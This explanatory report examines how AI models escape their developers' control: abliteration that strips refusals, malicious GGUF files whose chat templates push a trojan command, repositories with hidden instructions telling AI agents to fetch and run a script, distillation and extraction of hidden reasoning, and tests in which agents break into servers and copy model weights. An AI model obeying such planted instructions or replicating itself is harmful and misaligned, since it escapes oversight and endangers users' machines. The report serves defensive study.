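The security company TrendAI warns in *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* that once a browser's built-in model is installed, any website with an ordinary secure connection can run it. The owner of the computer sees no request for permission and no sign that the model is working, and Chrome sets no limit on how often a site may use it. Much of this is because Google wants websites to build on the model. But a site could also use the owner's processor and electricity for its own work without the owner noticing.

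Fleshman and Lucas examined a more serious misuse. They showed that an intruder who had already broken into a computer could use Chrome's model there, for instance to find valuable documents, though the model would not help with the break-in itself. Criminals who use a hosted model for this need an account, which the provider can close, and their requests cross the network, where a security team may notice them. Chrome's model requires no account, and requests to it stay on the computer.

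Fleshman and Lucas reported to Google that an intruder could also bypass the check that is supposed to make Chrome wait for a user's action before downloading the model. Google declined to fix this. Its security policy excludes attacks by software that already runs with the user's permissions, on the grounds that such software can do anything the user can. This is a sensible way to define a browser flaw, because Chrome cannot protect a computer that someone else controls. But it leaves the added risk with the owner, who may not know the model is there.

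The added risk is probably modest for now. Gemini Nano needed a detailed plan to work reliably, and an intruder could install their own small model instead, although a file of several gigabytes is slow to transfer and easier to notice. Companies can use Chrome's management policies to disable the model on all their machines, and home users can turn it off in the settings. The same question will arise with other software. Microsoft is adding similar functions to its Edge browser using a small model called Phi, and Windows already lets programs use a local Phi model on some newer computers.

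## How copies are altered after they leave the developer

Anyone who holds a model's weights can change them. Many people upload their altered version for others, who may change it again. These altered versions are called derivative models, and a popular release can lead to a large number of them, directly or through other derivatives. The original developer usually has no part in making them, so users depend on the care and honesty of people they may know only by an account name.

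### How one model becomes a family

A programmer can train a model further on new material, such as legal contracts, which adjusts the existing weights and costs far less than starting from scratch. Programmers can also merge two models with the same design, most simply by averaging their weights, so that a weight of 0.4 in one and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.5. Others compress a model, usually by quantisation, to fit it on a smaller machine. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* reports more than 180,000 quantised models on Hugging Face in January 2026, many of them redistributed by third parties. Repackaging changes things such as the file format, the settings or the name, but leaves the weights alone.

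Mistral made Miqu, the model that leaked from one of its customers in January 2024, by training Meta's Llama 2 further and quantising the result.

Suppose Llama 2 had contained a fault, such as wrong information about a medicine. Casper and colleagues note that it is hard to remove what a model has already learned, so Mistral's training would probably have left the fault in place unless the new material covered that medicine. Further training might also have hidden the fault, so that the model usually answered correctly but gave the wrong answer when someone phrased the question differently. If somebody had then merged Miqu with a model that lacked the fault, the averaging might have weakened or removed it. A tester who finds a fault in the ancestor therefore has to test each descendant separately.

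Licence terms can be lost more easily than faults because the terms are not in the weights. Meta's licence forbids military use, and Mistral could pass that condition on to its customers by contract. But whoever uploaded the leaked file had no right to license it, and the file's name mentioned neither company. Until Mistral's chief executive confirmed the file's origin three days later, users could only guess that Meta's terms might apply.

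If Meta had corrected a fault in Llama 2, the correction would not have reached Miqu, a leaked model that Mistral had trained from Llama 2, because Miqu was a separate, altered copy of the weights. Mistral would have had to repeat its training on the corrected version, quantise the result and get it to the people who had downloaded the leaked file. When a model is several stages removed from the original, the developers at each stage have to rebuild their own versions. Suppose half of them did so, which is an invented and probably generous figure. A correction would then reach only one in eight models three stages down.

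Casper and colleagues add that these chains often cross national borders, which makes it harder to establish who is responsible for harm. A single participant can also insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, and everyone who builds on that version may inherit it.

### Why safeguards are weak in a copy

The filters around a hosted model are separate programs, so someone who runs a copy can leave them off. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training works by changing the weights, and someone who has the weights can change them again to remove the refusals. The model generally still contains the information it was trained to withhold, so that person does not have to supply it.

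Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at best make this laborious. They report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

Removing refusals from a language model used to take expert knowledge, but WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that free software can now do it in minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said a laptop that cost about $400 was enough. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular technique, abliteration, up from about 600 in 2024. Transformer, a publication about AI, counted more than 6,500 models without refusals in July.

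AI Forensics, a European research group, put the number of models on Hugging Face at over 2.9 million that month, so Transformer's count is about 0.2% of the total. The count doesn't measure the number of distinct altered models, because one model may appear several times in different sizes and formats, or the number of users, because thousands of people may use a single file.

Hugging Face's rules focus more on what people might do with a model than on whether it refuses requests. The platform's terms, as archived in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, require uploaders to take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that their content could produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The company can remove content and suspend accounts. On a strict reading, the requirement might cover a language model that will write anything, but Hugging Face does not seem to apply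 it that way, since thousands of these models have stayed on the site under names that make clear what they are.

Some companies now rent out altered models as hosted services. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes a company that offers a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 that does not refuse requests, through a web page and an API. Its co-founder says that people who defend computer systems need to reproduce attacks that ordinary models refuse to help with. Some security firms agree, while others prefer to train existing models themselves for this work. The service had no robust identity checks at the time of the report. Customers also don't need their own powerful hardware, so the cost of running a large model no longer keeps casual users away.

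### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer might make a released model safer by never teaching it the dangerous material. An attacker could not then get that knowledge from the model just by removing its refusals, and would have to find suitable material and train the model on it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025) by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters.

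The researchers tried to keep the models from learning "biothreat proxy knowledge", their name for facts about viruses, laboratory techniques and related subjects that are fairly harmless themselves. Testing a model on these facts indicates whether it also knows related, more dangerous material. To find documents containing such facts, the researchers had another AI model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents. They then searched the training data for documents with at least two of those terms. About 91.6% of the documents in the main training stage had fewer than two, so they passed this check.

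The simplest filter removed every suspicious document, which amounted to 8.42% of documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage that used higher-quality text. Many of those documents were harmless, so O'Brien and colleagues also tried a gentler filter in the final stage. A small language model checked each suspicious document and kept the ones it classified as safe, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

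A model could beat chance on the standard multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer gave a score of 46%, compared with 25% for guessing at random among four answers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a second test in which the model judged each possible answer separately, so that it could not compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test.

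O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by training them on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, using about 305 million tokens of text. The models resisted substantially throughout. They withstood more than ten times as much hostile training as models protected by circuit-breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit-breaking alone |
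|---|---|---|
| Hostile training on the missing subject | Resisted for 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner |
| Harmless training on Wikipedia text | Knowledge stayed low | Protection soon failed |
| A passage containing the answer | Usually used it to answer | Often could not use it |
| Hostile training and a passage together | Failed | Failed |

The Wikipedia result suggests that a company could accidentally undo circuit-breaking by training a model further on its own documents, though it could not teach the model virology by accident this way.

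Filtering did not clearly reduce the models' general ability. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on questions from 53 subjects outside biology and on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. However, O'Brien and colleagues did not train any of their models to compete with the best of that size, and standard tests may not detect subtler losses from removing so many documents.

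The method's main weakness is that a model can still use information it has not learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of another AI model, and the filtered models did well when given a scientific abstract containing each answer. An agent that can search the web might therefore find what its developer left out of its training. A person could use the same search engine without the model, which limits the added danger, though a model might still help a novice understand the results. No combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text.

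Ten thousand steps is also a modest amount of training. O'Brien and colleagues needed 17 hours on two graphics chips, which would cost about $136 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. They expect the training text to be the greater obstacle. Experts had spent more than $200,000 on the harmless dataset and its test questions, and dangerous material should be harder to collect. It is reasonable to think this would stop a novice with a laptop, but it is much less likely to stop a government laboratory, which may already have the material and the experts.

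Later results are mixed. In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues cite further work in which filtering reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, but also a study that found one version of filtering ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics and for attitudes, such as a willingness to insult people, which a model can learn without any specialist text. Cybersecurity remains an open question because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and O'Brien led *Deep Ignorance* and also wrote the review, so the review is not an independent assessment of their method.

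Developers have to filter the data before they train a model, so filtering can't help with models already in circulation. But it is one of the few safeguards that don't depend on the goodwill of whoever holds the copy.

### Tampered model files, November 2026

People can also make a downloaded model dangerous without altering its weights. In November 2026 the security researcher Düzgün, whose findings Malspark published, scanned 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five that contained malware or instructions to fetch it. Users had downloaded the five models 2,428 times, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. In *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, a report for the Hong Kong news site HK01, 黃 dates that figure to 27 November and reports 2,807 downloads by the time Hugging Face removed the models on 29 November.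 In *Hugging Face malware scan shows the power of looking inside*, Linford (2026) also reports that the company disabled them.

An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of the models as GGUF files, each with a Windows program attached after the weights. Software that runs GGUF files stops reading before that point, so the models worked normally. On 26 November Mir2k changed the chat template, the part of the file that formats conversations for the model. From then on, the model began every answer with a command that, if the user ran it, would unpack and start the hidden program. The program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam.

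The other three models, from an account called timdedid, contained hidden instructions for AI agents. The instructions told any agent that could run commands to download and run a script. Düzgün could not determine what the script did. An agent whose owner let it act without approval could have followed the instructions before anyone noticed.

HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* reports that Mir2k uploaded the first model on 14 November with the malware already inside, but did not add a way to start it until an update on 26 November. Anyone who tested the model in those twelve days would have found nothing wrong with its answers.

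That first model was called Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF. The name suggests that Alibaba made the original, someone called Huihui removed its refusals and Mir2k only converted the file. That history may be false, because 黃 reports that Mir2k borrowed well-known names to attract searches. Users who want a model without refusals cannot get one from the original developer, so they have to trust an intermediary whose version the developer has no reason to check.

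Chatting with Mir2k's models did no harm unless the user also ran the suggested command, and many downloads may have come before the command appeared, so the download figure is not a count of victims. Five repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, although Düzgün's scan may have missed other kinds of attack. By contrast, according to The Next Web (2026), Protect AI, a company that scans models for Hugging Face, reported about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of more than four million models, or about 1.3%. That category is so broad that most of those models may be harmless.

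An earlier attack used a separate program instead of the model file. In May 2026 criminals copied the description of an OpenAI model called Privacy Filter and told users to start the model by running a script, which installed software that stole passwords. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated the number. Users could have avoided this attack by downloading only the weights, but that would not have protected them from Mir2k's files.

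Düzgün released a free tool that looks for hidden programs and suspicious templates, and can make a clean copy of a GGUF file with the original weights. This works because the attackers did not change the weights. A backdoor trained into the weights would be much harder to find, since nobody can read a model's behaviour directly from them.

### The ordinary uses of altered models

Most reasons for altering a model are ordinary. A university can train a model on a language its developer neglected, and a company can adapt one to its own technical vocabulary, without asking permission.

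Safety research also depends on altered models. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues further trained a small open-weight model on about 198,000 examples so that it could judge suspicious documents. They also published the models they had trained with part of the data removed, so that other researchers could study how the removal changes a model's inner workings and behaviour.

The case for removing a model's refusals is narrower than the case for open weights. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued that defenders "need the same capabilities" as attackers, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). But accounts of the incident do not mention any alteration to GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used, so the episode is better evidence for open weights than for removing refusals. Some security testers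 need a model that will imitate an attacker, but they could often get one from a service that checks who they are.

Universities, companies and criminals use much the same techniques to alter models, so a ban on altering them would stop all three. It makes more sense to act against particular files, as Hugging Face did with the five files in November. Removing a file can protect people who would otherwise download malware by mistake, but it does little to stop someone who wants a model without refusals and can make one at home. Before release, the developer can still decide what the model learns, so that is its best opportunity to keep out knowledge that could help cause mass deaths.

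## Copying a model through its answers

Even if a developer keeps a model's weights on its own servers, customers still receive the model's answers. A rival can use those answers for distillation, which means training a student model to imitate the teacher model that produced them. If the student acquires the teacher's programming skill, that skill has spread even though the weights never left the developer's servers.

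### How distillation works

Someone who distils a model starts by choosing prompts that exercise the skill they want to copy, often thousands of variations on a few kinds of task. They send the prompts to the teacher model, save the replies and discard the bad ones. With programming tasks, for instance, they can run the code and keep only what works. Then they train the student model, usually one that can already read and write, to give similar replies.

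In the classic form of distillation, the person training the student can also see the probability the teacher gives to each possible next token. Suppose both models have to continue the sentence "The capital of Tanzania is", and each city's name is a single token.

| Next token | Teacher's probability, p | Student's probability, q | p × ln(p ÷ q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodoma | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
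| Dar es Salaam | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.21. This total, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero only when they match. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce its average over many prompts and every position in the replies.

Customers of a hosted model usually see only the text. The teacher's reply might contain "Dodoma", with no sign that the teacher also gave Dar es Salaam a 20% chance. Training can then only make the student more likely to write the token that appeared, by reducing −ln(q), here 0.92. Over many replies this pushes the student towards the teacher's probabilities, but it takes far more data. Even after 100 replies to the same prompt, an estimate of that 20% chance would typically be off by about four percentage points. Training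 on text does, however, work even if the two models divide words into tokens differently.

A teacher can also grade the student's own attempts. The student tries a task several times, and training reinforces the attempts with the best grades. This form of reinforcement learning can teach the student solutions that the teacher never wrote.

### Permission

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a routine way for developers to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models for customers. The American security agencies that accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in September 2026 also called the technique itself legitimate, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

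Distilling another company's model can break that company's terms. OpenAI's terms, for example, prohibited customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. A customer can also break rules about who may use the service. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so a company there that gains access through a false account has broken that rule before it trains a model.

### Alpaca

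In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford University showed in *Alpaca* how cheap distillation could be. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce more in the same style, which gave them 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then used those examples to train the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which Meta was sharing with researchers. The training took three hours on eight graphics chips and cost less than $100.

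The five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. With 179 comparisons, chance alone could shift the result by about seven percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a modest difference in quality. The test covered everyday requests such as writing emails. Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003 seemed to. For example, it wrongly named Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital.

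The researchers put a demonstration online and later withdrew it, saying that it had mostly served its purpose, that hosting it cost money and that their content filters were inadequate. But they had already published the 52,000 examples and the training recipe, so anyone with LLaMA's weights could make a similar model. They had barred commercial use, partly because LLaMA's licence required it and partly because of OpenAI's rule on competing models.

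### The allegations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic said the company wanted | What pointed to the company |
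|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to political questions | Request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Programming, computer use, work as an agent | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and use of tools | Request data, infrastructure and timing that fitted its product plans |

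The evidence about MiniMax is the strongest. Anthropic says it watched that campaign while it was under way, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. DeepSeek's total is small enough that a company might reach it by testing a rival's product. But the requests Anthropic describes, in which Claude had to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, are harder to explain as testing.

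Anthropic described this evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. It also has an interest in the outcome, since it used the allegations to argue for chip export controls it already supported. None of the three companies had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* reports that China's commerce ministry later said such accusations had no factual or legal basis.

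In June, Anthropic told American senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot denied that K3 came from distillation.

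Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It mentions one distillation case that involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, which relays Bloomberg's account, Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 false accounts and presenting the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic counted nearly 300,000 such requests in ten days, and more than 23 million exchanges with Moonshot between May and July.

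If that is true, Moonshot's customers supplied real prompts, so it did not need to invent them. It could send each answer to the customer and also use it as training material. The customers did not know that their words were going to an American company. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of similarly forwarding its customers' conversations, and said that this traffic had exposed working credentials for a Russian government database.

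### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers usually hide this text, called the chain of thought, and show customers a summary at most. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls these steps a prime target for distillation. The hidden text includes abandoned attempts and corrections that the student model can't get from the final answer alone.

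On 30 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a campaign to extract such text from its models. It had recorded 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and said it had stopped the activity by 28 July. It linked a core group of accounts to people associated with Moonshot but did not know whether one actor was behind all of the accounts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI gave no success rate, so the requests may have extracted little text.

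In the same disclosure, OpenAI confirmed that outside researchers had found weaknesses in how it protected the hidden text, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Xint, a company that looks for software flaws, published one of them on 26 October. It found that it could recover a model's reasoning through a feature of OpenAI's API that compresses long conversations into an encrypted form. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw three days before Xint published it and paid Xint $6,000. Xint argued that the flaw could have allowed large-scale distillation, but it did not report training a model on what it recovered.

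OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* has since reported that, in the company's own automated tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. These results are stronger evidence of protection against the attacks OpenAI tried than against attacks nobody has thought of yet, since the protections OpenAI had already added in August did not cover the feature Xint exploited.

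### How much of the teacher reaches the student

Unlike a downloaded copy of the teacher, a student model made by distillation has its own weights and often a different design. It learns only from the teacher's answers to the chosen prompts, so if none of the prompts cover Portuguese tax law, the student learns nothing about it from the teacher.

A model trained on another model's answers easily picks up habits of style. Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, which Taori and colleagues attributed to the short answers in its training examples. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that Kimi K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of the answers he analysed. This suggests that K3's training material included text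 written by Claude. But such text is also all over the internet, so the finding doesn't establish that Moonshot collected it through false accounts. It is even weaker evidence of where K3's programming ability came from.

Evidence about skills is harder to find. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student on a teacher's programming and defensive cybersecurity work. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw only what customers normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. The first copy generally did better at first. After further reinforcement learning, however, it stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing power tested, and the other copy did better with less, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. Seeing the hidden reasoning therefore seems to help, but not always. The comparison does not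 show how much either copy learned from the teacher, and OpenAI ran it on its own models.

Safeguards often fail to carry over to the student. It does not get the filters that run alongside a hosted model. It could learn to refuse dangerous requests if the saved answers included refusals, but anyone collecting useful answers would probably throw refusals away. Anthropic and OpenAI both emphasise this danger, which would exist even if the student copied only one dangerous skill without the safeguards.

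To measure how much of a student's ability comes from the teacher, a researcher would have to train two copies of the same student, one on the teacher's answers and one on an equal amount of other good material, and compare their performance. Even Alpaca lacks this comparison. LLaMA had already learned language and many facts from its original training, and the 52,000 examples mostly taught it to follow instructions.

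The published figures for Kimi K3 measure how much Moonshot allegedly collected, which is a poor guide to how much it gained. If each of the 23 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 46 billion tokens, or about 0.3% of an assumed training set of 15 trillion. A small share can still matter a great deal at the end of training, as it did for Alpaca. But Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July, so any exchanges after that date came too late to train that version.

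K3 also beat Claude Opus 4.8 on several tests, including programming. Anthropic said that the customer requests Moonshot forwarded went mostly to Opus models. A model that outperforms the one it copied has probably learned a good deal elsewhere, although Kratsios named the stronger Fable as the source. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the distillation claims, and some highlighted K3's technical innovations.

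In their September advisory, the American agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the accused companies' AI strategy, CyberScoop reports. The agencies may have secret evidence for this, but the public evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that some of these companies probably used Claude's answers on a large scale and saved time by doing so.

### Controls on accounts and their cost

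A provider can make distillation harder by checking who opens an account, limiting how many requests each account may send and looking for suspicious patterns, but none of these measures works well alone.

A rate limit is easy to evade with enough accounts. If a provider allowed 1,000 requests a day, one account would need more than 35 years to make the 13 million exchanges attributed to MiniMax, but 1,000 accounts could make them in 13 days. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February allegation averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, a number a busy programmer could easily reach. In OpenAI's July case, users averaged about four requests each over two days, and a limit low enough to stop that would make the service useless.

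Rate limits therefore depend on making new accounts hard to get. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most often. The extra checks inconvenience students, researchers and small companies. Resellers weaken these controls. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with ordinary requests from other customers.

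Detection software compares accounts. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of accounts with the same payment details look suspicious. Because honest customers vastly outnumber fraudulent ones, even a low error rate can flag many honest accounts. Suppose that a provider has one million honest accounts and 20,000 fraudulent ones, and that its software catches 95% of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 19,000 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones, so about a third of the flagged accounts would be honest.

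OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. That total does not show how many of the accounts belonged to honest users. OpenAI has warned that its safeguards against cyber misuse might mistakenly pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A company running a long automated job on the model could lose hours of work to such a mistake. A provider can reduce the harm by slowing a suspicious account or asking its owner for more information before closing it.

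Hiding the reasoning also disadvantages customers, who cannot read the steps that led to a wrong answer. Some providers may also alter answers to make them less useful for training. Anthropic says it is developing such measures and doesn't want them to affect legitimate customers. The two aims conflict to some extent, because a clear and complete answer is useful to a person and to a student model for the same reasons.

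Writers at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, doubt that any restriction short of a ban will stop the trade in access. They think the US government's June order on Mythos and Fable probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because it effectively kept everyone else from using the models.

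## AI systems that copy themselves

In the cases described so far, a person made each copy by downloading a file, posting a torrent or training a student model on saved answers. Computer worms, which criminals have used for decades, spread without anyone's help by copying themselves from one machine to the next. In 2026, several research groups showed on test networks that an AI agent can spread in a similar way and set up working language models on the machines it reaches. If an agent copied its own model's weights this way outside a laboratory, the copies would run on other people's computers, where the model's developer could not switch them off.

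### What self-copying requires

To spread by itself, software has to reach another machine, copy its files there, start running, and repeat this from the new machine. An ordinary worm can be very small, so copying and starting it takes little time. An AI system that copies its own weights has to transfer gigabytes of them, and it also needs inference code that suits the new machine and enough memory for both.

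An AI system that reaches another machine must still copy its model's weights there to replicate itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face's systems, but the model behind them was still running at OpenAI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) links the incident to the debate about AI systems escaping control.

A self-copying AI system also has to spread faster than people remove it, so each copy must produce, on average, more than one new copy before someone removes it. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic said that even a slow network of hijacked smart-home devices could keep growing if the devices infected enough others.

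Suppose that every copy makes one new copy every three days. Without any removals, the number doubles every three days, so one copy becomes 1,024 after ten doublings, or 30 days. Now suppose that defenders remove a fraction f of all copies at the end of each three-day period. The number of copies after k periods is then, on average:

(2 × (1 − f))^k

| Share removed every three days | Change per period | Average number of copies after 30 days |
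|---|---|---|
| None | × 2.0 | 1,024 |
| 10% | × 1.8 | 357 |
| 30% | × 1.4 | 29 |
| 40% | × 1.2 | 6 |
| 50% | × 1.0 | 1 |
| 60% | × 0.8 | 0.1 |

Defenders can stop the growth without finding every copy, as long as they remove more than half of the copies in the time it takes the number to double. A modest improvement in removal also makes a large difference, because its effect compounds. Raising the share removed from 30% to 40% cuts the number of copies after 30 days by almost four-fifths.

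The formula also assumes there is always another vulnerable machine to infect. At three days per doubling, one copy would become more than two million after 21 doublings, or 63 days, but real growth would slow well before the copies ran out of targets.

Anthropic also described a replicator that would steal people's credentials and use them to run a hosted model instead of carrying model weights, according to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. It would have much less to copy, but every copy would stop once the provider cancelled the credentials.

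### Mirai and Kimwolf

A botnet is a network of hijacked machines that follow a criminal's instructions. The botnets Mirai and Kimwolf show how many badly protected household devices an attacker can collect. Neither needed a language model to spread.

In 2016, the criminals behind Mirai used home routers, internet-connected cameras and similar devices they had hijacked to flood Sony's PlayStation Network with traffic. The attack also hit Dyn, a company that helped computers find websites by name. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* reports that Amazon, PayPal, Reddit and other sites became unreachable for many people in the United States and parts of Europe. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue.

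Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote a 2017 study of Mirai, told Engadget that people had not thought devices like cameras would be useful to an attacker. A single camera has little computing power, but many together can send enough traffic to overwhelm a company. Mirai ran on several kinds of processor, but a person had to adapt the program to each one, which an AI agent might be able to do itself.

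Kimwolf, a later botnet, infected more than two million devices at its peak, according to ETV Bharat. Most were off-brand Android TV boxes, cheap devices that play internet video on a television. Owners rarely have a reason to inspect a box that still works, and nobody else is responsible for monitoring it.

A weight-based replicator could easily break into these devices but would struggle to run on them. A TV box with 4 GB of memory has no room for even an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight, because the weights alone would take up all 4 GB. A server with a data-centre chip could run a much larger model, but owners are more likely to protect such servers.

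### The first tests of the separate skills

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that measure the skills an AI agent would need to replicate itself. The tasks cover obtaining money or computing power, copying weights out of a developer's systems, setting up copies on new machines and keeping them running there.

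UK AISI tested seven leading models and found that none could yet do every part of copying itself. They were good at dealing with companies that rent out computers, but struggled to set up copies and keep access to the machines. One of the hardest tasks required an agent to create copies of itself across a network, and each copy then had to do the same.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but the score counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts at a task would pass by this measure slightly more often than not. Allowing ten attempts is a reasonable way to look for early signs of an ability, because an attacker can try more than once, but a high score does not mean that the model was reliable. UK AISI also warned that a model could succeed at all the separate tasks and still be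 unable to combine them.

### Palisade's chain of servers

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the whole process of self-replication in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave an agent control of one machine and told it to break into a second, copy a model's weights and harness there, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Each target had no defences and one deliberately placed, fairly easy flaw, which the agent had to find itself.

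| Model directing the agent | Total runs | Refused | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues reported the rates without refusals. This is the right way to measure what the open-weight Qwen models can do, because someone who holds the weights can remove the refusals. For the hosted Claude and GPT models, a refusal is a real obstacle, and the provider can also close the account.

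Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on the target instead. Opus 4.6's 81% success rate measures how well a strong hosted model can install a weaker open-weight one. Without continued access to Opus, Qwen would have to make the next copy, and its own success rate was 19%.

The number of runs is also small. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 50%, so it might be better or worse than Qwen3.6-27B. But the rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released nine months later, is much too large to be chance.

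The main difficulty came after breaking in. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs it did not refuse, but only 19% ended with a working copy. It most often failed when it handed the copying to a second agent, which then had to find the model's files.

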